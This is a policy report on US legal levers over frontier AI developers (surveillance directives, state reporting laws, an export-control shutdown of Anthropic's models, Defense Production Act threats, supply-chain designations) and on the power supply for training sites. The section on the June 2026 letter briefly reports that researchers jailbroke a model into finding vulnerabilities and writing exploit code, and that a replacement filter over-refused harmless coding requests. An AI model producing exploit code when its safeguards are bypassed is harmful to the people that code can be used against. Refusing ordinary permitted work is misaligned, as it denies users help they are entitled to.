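Only an "electronic communication service provider" has to obey a Section 702 directive. The original definition covered telephone companies, email and cloud services, and other communication providers with access to people's messages. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that an unnamed company did not meet that definition, and a review court agreed the next year. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that the dispute concerned a data centre for cloud computing.

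Congress widened the definition that same month. The new clause, which ODNI reproduces, adds any other service provider with access to equipment that is used, or "may be used", to carry or store communications. It exempts hotels and other public accommodation, dwellings, certain community facilities and places that serve food, but not data centres. A colocation landlord that never handles a message can receive a directive because its staff can reach the tenants' racks and cables.

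The Justice Department told senators in 2024 that it would apply the clause only to the type of company involved in the court case. That promise limits how the government uses the clause but doesn't change the statute. It probably gives data-centre operators little protection, since the case reportedly concerned one of them.

The change expands the range of companies that may have to help the government without changing whom the government may target. An American developer renting a hall in Virginia does not become a lawful target just because its landlord is now covered. If a French developer rents the same hall, the government can now also secretly enlist the landlord, which may know the building's network connections better than the developer does. Encrypting traffic before it leaves the racks would limit what the landlord could provide.

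### Section 702 since its repeal

An expiry clause repealed Section 702 on 12 June 2026, along with the rest of Title VII of FISA. *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (ABC News, 2026) had reported that attempts at a temporary extension failed. Collection continues because the law keeps existing orders, authorisations and directives valid until they expire. According to lawmakers and congressional aides, the FISA court approved a new certification in March. The order remains secret, but *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

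Commentators have suggested that companies might now refuse to comply. A company could argue that the repeal ended its duty to obey or removed its legal protection for giving customers' data to the government. But the Congressional Research Service points to transition rules that keep directives in effect and preserve protection from lawsuits for companies that obey them. The surveillance court can still order a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it does not.

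In a 2008 case, Yahoo challenged a directive issued under an earlier surveillance law that had since expired. The surveillance court held that similar transition wording kept the directive in force and preserved the court's own jurisdiction. Yahoo later disclosed that the government had threatened to fine it $250,000 a day. Given this precedent, a company that refused today would have a weak case, though it could still challenge a particular directive as unlawful.

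Congress had not restored Section 702 by 4 December 2026, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a review on the community news site anoni.net. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA wrote to Congress asking it to renew the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan by Senator Mike Rounds and others to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants to act before then because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Sledge reports that Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose a renewal without major reforms.

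Much of the argument over Section 702 is about whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. Such a rule might give some protection to an American developer but would give none to a French one. The law's definition of a provider matters more to data-centre companies. The Congressional Research Service describes one Senate bill that would narrow that definition and a House bill that would extend Section 702 unchanged.

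If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual FISA order, based on probable cause, for each target after the certification expires. Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley have urged the administration to look for alternatives, including a new executive order if necessary. A training site will probably outlast several rounds of this dispute, so a developer would be unwise to choose a country assuming that Section 702 has ended permanently.

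The repeal also ended Title VII's requirement that agencies obtain a court order, based on probable cause, before targeting an American outside the United States. An American engineer posted to a site in Norway is now protected mainly by Executive Order 12333, which requires approval from the Attorney General instead of a judge.

### Reporting duties in California and New York

State laws on frontier AI require developers to report information regularly, even without an investigation or lawsuit. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

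These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from theft. They must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so under this rule the state might never learn of a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service.

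Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and negotiated amendments with legislators that brought it closely in line with California's law. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Neither law requires a developer to hand over weights, code or training data. In California, a developer may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, and the public can't use the state's records law to obtain the developer's confidential reports to officials. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. Training in Norway would not avoid these duties, because SB 53 counts the computing used to train a model wherever the chips are.

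## Orders to stop, withhold or hand over a model

A developer that obeys a subpoena keeps its model and can go on selling it. Other American powers apply to the model itself or to the company's business. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to take Anthropic's two newest models out of service worldwide, and the location of the data centres made no difference.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

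On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The report that set off the case came from Amazon, which is Anthropic's operator and an investor in the company.

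At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)" of either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This included giving access to any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

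The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the Export Administration Regulations, can privately inform a company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. BIS had sent such letters to Nvidia about chips for China, but had never used one to cut off access to an AI model. Wilful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, which probably helps explain why Anthropic complied before arguing.

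The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor. It later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to limit what an attacker could do.

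The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it, S&P Global (2026) reports. He declined to confirm a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, and said the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

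On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but the filter also refused harmless coding requests more often. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. S&P Global calls the reversal partial, perhaps because Anthropic was still working out with officials who else could use Mythos 5.

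### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that regulation an odd choice, because the letter covered foreigners from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

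Both grounds also require an export, a reexport or a transfer. A user who sends a prompt gets an answer but never receives the weights. The regulations do treat some disclosures inside the United States as exports. Releasing controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, for example, is a "deemed export" to Canada.

Answering a prompt probably does not release the technology behind the model. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule it explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

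The government could reply that enough answers amount to the technology itself, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The counterargument in Harvard Law Review is that the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner ordinary compiled software as a deemed export, even though an engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

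Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the theory that a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they help someone carry out a cyberattack. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if the developer's filters could not reliably block them.

No court decided any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so the next challenger would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

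### Whether a foreign site would have helped

Anthropic would have had to obey the letter even if both models had run in Norway, because Commerce addressed it to the company and the letter covered foreign persons everywhere. A Norwegian site would probably have made compliance harder.

An export leaves the United States. A reexport goes from one foreign country to another, as when a developer copies weights from Norway to Sweden. An in-country transfer changes the user or the use within one foreign country, as when a developer hands the weights to a new Norwegian operator in Norway. Releasing controlled technology to an Indian administrator at the Norwegian site could count as a reexport to India.

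A developer that received such a letter could keep the model running for its American staff if its cluster were in Indiana. In Norway, most of the people with access to the machines would be foreign persons who needed a licence. If the letter arrived during a training run, the Indiana site could continue with a smaller team, but the Norwegian site might have to stop.

Hosting abroad would also give the government a better legal argument. In June, the weakest part of its argument was the claim that answering a prompt is an export. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. Training in Norway would put the weights there. Storing an encrypted backup in Norway may not be an export, because the regulations exempt technology that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, but training requires decrypted weights. The developer could still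 object that weights in Norway are unlikely to reach Chinese or Russian military intelligence, but Commerce relied on that risk in June to restrict access from every country, including Norway.

### Chips and models made outside the United States

American export law also covers some goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip from a Taiwanese factory falls under the American regulations if certain American technology, software or equipment went into making it. Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025) notes that a version of this rule applies to advanced computing chips. Nvidia processors in Norway therefore remain subject to American law after delivery. A developer might need a reexport licence from Washington to move them to another country, for example after a dispute with its host government, and a licence for an in-country transfer to sell them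 to a Norwegian company.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend this control from chips to models. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes. The framework would also have covered some weights produced abroad using chips under American control.

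The framework let eighteen allies, including Norway and France, import chips fairly freely, but capped imports by most other countries. American cloud companies that wanted a general authorisation to build abroad would have had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, days before companies had to comply. It promised a replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, but Mayer Brown described the administration's position in June 2026 as a policy of non-enforcement. If the text is still in the regulations, a future administration could revive the rule faster than it could write a new one.

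Without the framework, no general rule puts a French developer's model under American export law merely because the developer trained it on Nvidia chips. The model might still fall under that law if it contains American-origin technology, such as code licensed from a laboratory in California. Otherwise, Commerce's main power over the developer is its control of the chips.

Commerce's 2022 chip rules, widened in 2023, are narrower than the framework. They require licences for advanced chips going to China and several dozen other countries, including the Gulf states, but generally not for chips going to Norway or France unless the buyer's parent company is in a country such as China. Buying Chinese chips instead is risky for any company with American business, because Commerce warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend processors anywhere might violate American export controls.

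An operator can also lose its supply of chips because of who its shareholders are. A September 2025 rule extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses in which they own at least half. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule that November until 9 November 2026, "absent a future extension". A developer renting from an operator with a large Chinese shareholder needs to check whether the rule applies again.

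### The Defense Production Act

Four months before the export letter, the Pentagon tried to change the terms on which Anthropic supplied its models under an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's main model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using it for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to lift the restrictions on its services. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records his threats that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and keep it out of government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

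The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defence and put them ahead of other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. A developer might therefore have to serve the military before its other customers. A data-centre operator might have to give a government project the chips that a developer had booked for training, which could delay a model even if the developer itself received no order.

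It is much less clear that the government could use the Act to demand a copy of the weights or a model without safeguards. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic could have argued that it had never supplied Claude to the Pentagon without the two restrictions. The original Act also allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has ruled on the question. The Act's main powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

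An American developer would remain subject to these powers wherever it trained, but a Norwegian operator with no American business would probably be outside them. Location matters more for a 1948 law that lets the president take over a "plant, mine, or other facility" whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces, because officials could use it to take over a building in Indiana but not one in Norway. No president appears to have used the law on a data centre.

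### The supply-chain-risk designations

Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, one of which was section 3252 of title 10. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026) found no earlier use of that section against an American company. The section's previous targets were foreign companies such as Kaspersky of Russia and Huawei of China.

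A designation restricts who may buy from a developer and for what purposes. It does not make the developer stop training or hand anything over. Hegseth's wider ban on contractors could have done far more damage, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have defence contracts. On a literal reading, they could no longer have rented chips to Anthropic, in Indiana or anywhere else. A Norwegian operator without Pentagon contracts could have kept renting chips to Anthropic, so using such an operator would have protected it against this order.

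In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose the wider ban and that the section 3252 designation was unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising the government's views on military AI. The threat to use the Defense Production Act helped Anthropic's case, since Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. According to evidence the government did not rebut, restoring the measures would have cost the company several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

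The government won the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one. That designation was made under section 4713 of title 41, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas considered the Pentagon's grounds sufficient to treat continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk. The ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

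### Government access before release

The government also asks developers to show it new models before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told officials to create a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access up to 30 days before a model's release. The order states that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have created one without a statute to support it.

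Developers have reason to think that refusing the request could have consequences. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they do not follow the order's procedure. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a wider release in July, and OpenAI then went ahead with it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The left-leaning think tank regards the result as de facto licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same view.

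The think tank also reports that officials finished the framework in early August without publishing it. It was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the European Union's AI Office can require access to a general-purpose model under a published law. A developer with a site in Europe could therefore face a European demand for a model that American officials had asked it not to share.

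Congress may replace these improvised arrangements with clearer powers. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in the House in July.

The American powers differ in legal force, and courts have tested only some of them:

| Power | Is it binding? | Have courts tested it? | What would change if an American developer trained abroad? |
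|---|---|---|---|
| Letter requiring an export licence for a model | Yes, immediately | No, the customer's lawsuit ended without a ruling | Compliance would probably be harder |
| Export licences for chips | Yes | Yes, in smuggling prosecutions | The developer might need a licence to deliver or move chips |
| Defense Production Act order | Yes, while the Act is in force | Not for AI models | A foreign operator might escape it, but the developer would not |
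| Section 3252 designation | No, a judge ruled it unlawful | Yes | Nothing |
| Section 4713 designation | Yes | Yes, an appeals court upheld it | Nothing |
| Review before release | No | No | Foreign governments might also demand access |

### What happened to Nexperia and Manus

Other governments have similar powers. Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and electronics. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to forbid Nexperia from moving assets, technology or staff for a year without his permission. He feared that its Chinese chief executive was shifting the company's capabilities to China. A court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a court-appointed manager.

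The day before the Dutch order, BIS issued a rule extending American export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. Wingtech was already on the blacklist, so the rule would have covered Nexperia. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to obtain an exemption.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers soon ran short. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, after talks with China and after some shipments had resumed. The court's measures remained in force, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company. The Dutch authorities had gained control of the headquarters but could not make the Chinese factory deliver. A developer that keeps its managers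 in one country and its chips in another could end up in the same position, with each government able to stop the part of the business in its own country.

The Chinese government has also acted against a company that had moved abroad. Manus, which makes an AI agent, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. The commerce ministry began examining whether the deal complied with China's rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In March 2026, according to press reports, the authorities barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April, the economic planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it.

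The company had moved to Singapore, but its founders were still Chinese citizens and its engineers had developed the early technology in China. The Chinese government could put pressure on people within its borders, so it did not need to control the Singapore office. However, it acted only after Meta had announced the purchase, and an order to undo a sale cannot remove knowledge the buyer's engineers have already gained.

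An American laboratory that moved its headquarters to Norway would have a similar problem. Its existing weights and code would still be American technology, and Commerce could use an "is informed" letter to stop the company from taking them. Many of its researchers would be American citizens with homes and families in California. A company that starts in Norway and trains its first model there leaves the American government much less to withhold, although it still needs the chips.

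## Which countries can power a frontier training site, and how soon

A developer can rule out several countries on electricity alone, before comparing their laws. It needs to know how much power a country can spare, what the power costs and, most importantly, the time to power, which is the time from choosing a site to having its electricity supply running. Published estimates usually count from when a project has its main permits, so the real wait is longer.

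### How much power a site needs

Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, was the largest in the world by power in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data center figures cover only the computing hardware. Cooling and other equipment can add 20 to 40 percent at peak, so New Carlisle probably needs more than 1.2 gigawatts (GW). About one in five of Epoch's estimates is likely to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

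The largest planned site in Epoch AI's data is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in spring 2028. The next four largest are also in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record would reach about 3,600 MW by spring 2028, more than any project Epoch counts as under way. Growth will therefore slow unless someone builds a larger campus quickly.

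Companies have announced larger sites. OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus in August, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). SpaceX wants up to 6 GW in Arizona, according to *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (Voltgrid News, 2026). An earlier Epoch AI forecast assumed past growth rates would continue and put the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 at 9 GW.

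A developer choosing a country today should therefore look for at least 1 gigawatt (GW), with room to double it. One gigawatt is the output of a typical nuclear power plant. A 1 GW site running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). That is nearly 2 percent of the 485 TWh that the world's data centres used in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expects the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030.

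### Grid queues, gas generators and local opposition

A developer that wants grid power applies to the utility or grid operator, which studies whether its lines and power stations could meet the extra demand at the busiest hour of the year. If they couldn't, someone has to build more before the grid can supply the site. New power stations must also wait to connect. In the United States, this took an average of five years in 2023, compared with less than two years in the early 2000s, Phillips-Robins and colleagues report. Delivery of large transformers in North America takes more than two years, and sometimes five.

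Queues exaggerate real demand, because developers apply in several places for a site they will build only once. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Most will presumably never open. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data-centre requests are dropped when the applicant has to pay.

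A developer may be able to connect sooner if it agrees to use less power when the grid is short of supply. The IEA estimates that the United States and the European Union could have room for about 110 GW of new data centres if those sites cut their grid demand 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. Training suits this arrangement better than serving customers does, since engineers can save a run and resume it later.

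The other way to avoid the queue for a grid connection is to generate electricity on site, usually with gas turbines or engines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American site takes 18 months to start with on-site gas and 30 months with a grid connection. They based these estimates partly on projects that bought their equipment before the worst shortages, so the advantage may be shrinking. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025. Large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive, and the manufacturer GE Vernova is sold out through 2028. currentclimatedp, in *The IEA Weighs in*, cites a wait of five years.

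The IEA doubts that on-site gas is clearly faster for large sites. It calculates that a developer must install 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the site needs, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in the chips' power demand. Kauf's presentation for the agency, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), counts 47 GW of on-site gas projects in the United States, but construction has started on only about a fifth of them.

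Smaller generators are easier to get. Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators for $3.4 billion, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). On the IEA's figures, those generators would reliably power a site of 1 to 1.3 GW. Most operators treat generators as temporary power until the grid connection arrives. Elon Musk said in November that Colossus 2 was getting a grid connection of almost 1 GW, although *SpaceX Colossus 2* (Voltgrid News, 2026) notes that the utility has not confirmed any figure.

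Local opposition can hold up a site even if it has its own generators, and burning gas on site gives residents air pollution to object to. Brookings reports that some American counties already have moratoriums on new data centres. In a Gallup survey from March 2026, cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), 71 percent of American adults opposed an AI data centre in their area. New York's governor issued an order on very large data centres in July, and the state still hasn't decided whether the order covers a disputed 500 MW project, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*. In Arizona, the attorney general has asked Cochise County to delay its vote on SpaceX's campus. Opposition has stopped few of the largest projects so far, but developers need to assess it in each county they consider, as well as comparing countries.

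### Twelve countries compared

The percentages in the table show how much of each country's annual electricity generation a 1 GW site would use. These percentages and the price comparisons are approximate. The baseline for prices is the average American industrial price, a little over $80 per MWh. Prices vary widely within large countries, and IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) reports that the war in the Middle East has raised generation costs in many regions. The times to power come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, whose model covers only five of the twelve countries. Norway's figure is the original target for the Narvik campus.

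| Country | Spare supply (share of output that 1 GW would use) | Industrial price | Time to power | Example of a large AI site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Varies by state (0.2%) | Baseline | 24 months | Fairwater Wisconsin, 2.3 GW by 2028 |
| United Arab Emirates | State can put AI sites first (5%) | Similar | 22 months before the war | Stargate UAE, 1.4 GW first phase |
| Saudi Arabia | Needs new plants and lines (2%) | Lower | Not modelled | Humain and xAI, 500 MW announced in 2025 |
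| Norway | Surplus in most years, crowded grid (6%) | Lower in the north | 17 months planned at Narvik | Narvik, 230 MW first phase |
| Sweden | Large surplus, mostly in the north (5%) | Lower in the north | Not modelled | Strängnäs, 750 MW planned |
| Iceland | Very little (over 40%) | Lower | Not modelled | None of frontier size |
| France | Large nuclear surplus (2%) | Higher | Two to three years | Fouju, 1.4 GW planned |
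| Britain | Net importer (3%) | About three times as high | 34 months | Northumberland, 720 MW planned |
| Canada | Hydro provinces ration large connections (1%) | Lower in hydro provinces | Probably two to three years | Wonder Valley, Alberta, several GW proposed |
| Japan | Crowded urban grids, imported fuel (1%) | About twice as high | Not modelled | Sakai, 150 MW planned |
| Malaysia | Tightening around Johor (5%) | Somewhat higher | Not modelled | Kulai, 500 MW planned |
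| China | Ample (0.1%) | Similar | Not modelled | Horinger, 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity |

The United States is the only country in the table where developers already run AI sites of about a gigawatt. The United Arab Emirates should be next, since Epoch expects the first 1.4 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus by January 2028. China has more than enough electricity for all the chips it can make, but American export controls would stop most foreign developers from bringing their own chips.

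France looks like the strongest European candidate. It exported about 90 TWh more electricity than it imported in 2024, roughly ten times what a 1 GW site would use in a year. The government has identified four sites near power stations where it promises an almost immediate grid connection. Sweden has enough surplus for a 1 GW site, but much of it is in the north and the lines to the south are congested. Canada could support a site of that size in Alberta, where developers can burn local gas. Saudi Arabia has the fuel and the money, though the Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) argues that the Gulf states need to expand their regional grid. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 TWh in 2023, so a 5 GW campus would take more than 5 percent of the region's output.

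The other five countries can realistically host only smaller sites over the next few years. A 1 GW site in Iceland would use more than two-fifths of the electricity the country generates, and aluminium smelters already use most of that electricity. Norway can support several hundred megawatts in one place. Japan and Malaysia have many data centres, but each typically draws far less than a gigawatt. In Britain, the planned Northumberland site should start in 2030 and reach its full 720 MW only in 2036.

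National averages can hide a good site, as South Korea shows. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give it 40 months, nearly the worst figure in their model, partly because its main new power line from the east coast to the Seoul region is eight years late. Yet the Korean company GS broke ground in November on a 1.2 GW data centre at Donghae, also on the east coast. Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Reportedly in Talks to Anchor GS's 2.4 GW Donghae Data Center* (2026) says neither company has confirmed the talks. The delay may even help the site, because power stations on the coast have electricity they cannot send to Seoul.

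### Whether the United States is short of power

IFP, an American think tank, argues that power constraints in the United States are pushing AI companies abroad. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called power his company's biggest problem. Brookings, however, describes the time it takes to get power in the United States as among the shortest anywhere.

These claims are compatible because, although much of the American grid has little room for a new gigawatt, a company can choose among fifty states and generate its own electricity while it waits for a grid connection. Brookings gives no figure for its claim, but the model's estimate for the United States supports it, at 24 months, second of ten countries. That estimate assumes a site in a state like Texas rather than Massachusetts. Texas lets new power stations connect before it has finished every grid upgrade, and orders them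 to produce less when the lines are full. Power stations there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the country.

In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, an American site on grid power takes 30 months and an average German site takes 42. These figures don't quite support their further suggestion that American timelines would look more like Germany's without on-site power. The choice of site within a country may matter more than the choice of country. Among the very large sites that Epoch tracks, most of them American, the time from construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). That range is wider than the 20-month gap between the fastest and slowest countries in the model.

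A country may be able to power one site quickly but lack the electricity for all the sites companies want. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that North America's share of the capacity in new proposals for sites above 100 MW fell from 80 percent in 2025 to 64 percent in the first half of 2026. Many proposals come to nothing, but the change suggests that developers are looking more widely. A company that has used up its good American sites might go abroad for speed, but one with a permitted site in Texas has no reason to do so.

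### What a month of delay costs

Suppose electricity for a 1 GW site costs $40 less per MWh abroad than in the United States. The site uses 8.76 million MWh a year, so the developer saves about $350 million annually. Suppose also that the site costs $40 billion, a little above published estimates of about $35 billion for New Carlisle, and that the developer writes this off over five years. That comes to $8 billion a year, or about $670 million a month. If the power arrives a month after the chips are installed, the developer loses the equivalent of nearly two years of savings on electricity.

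Most delays cost less than that, because chips usually arrive at the end of construction and a developer that expects a delay can buy them later. The financial model accounts for this. For a 100 MW American site, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay reduces the project's lifetime value by $543 million, while doubling the price of electricity reduces it by $441 million. They expect similar results at 1 GW because most costs grow in proportion to computing capacity. Multiplying by ten gives $5.4 billion for the delay and $4.4 billion for the doubled price.

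| Change at a 1 GW American site | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $1.8 billion |
| One-year delay | $5.4 billion |
| Electricity costs 50% more | $2.2 billion |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $4.4 billion |
| State tax incentives end | $3.4 billion |

Each month of delay therefore costs $450 million to $600 million, about the same as paying 10 to 13 percent more for electricity over the site's whole life. The price of electricity matters so little because a 1 GW site paying $80 per MWh would spend only about $700 million a year on it, less than a tenth of the yearly write-off.

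Anthropic might pay $3.4 billion for generators to get power sooner. Based on the same figures, and excluding fuel costs, the purchase is worthwhile if it brings a gigawatt into use about six to eight months earlier.

A large enough gap in electricity prices can outweigh a difference in waiting time, and Britain is the clearest case. Its industrial electricity costs about three times as much as America's. On the model's American figures, paying triple would cost a 1 GW site $8.8 billion over its life, while Britain's extra ten-month wait would cost about $5 billion. A developer would need both the cheaper electricity and the faster connections that the British government has promised in its "AI Growth Zones".

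Frontier developers also have reason to hurry because the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. This record is growing faster than the record for power because newer chips do more work per watt. At that rate, a cluster designed to match the computing record on its planned opening date would have less than a third of the record capacity if it opened a year late.

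In the model, a developer also gives up little by choosing the second-best country. A site in the United Arab Emirates is worth 3.5 percent more than an American one, and a war that delayed it by six months and raised its costs would make it worth 1.7 percent less than the American one. A difference that small is a weak reason to overlook doubts about a host state's laws, though avoiding an extra year's wait for power is a much stronger one.

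### Training across several sites

A developer that can't find 2 GW in one place may be able to train a model across several smaller sites. In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a complete copy of the model and trains on different data. After every step, the sites average their corrections to the weights, so they all start the next step with the same weights.

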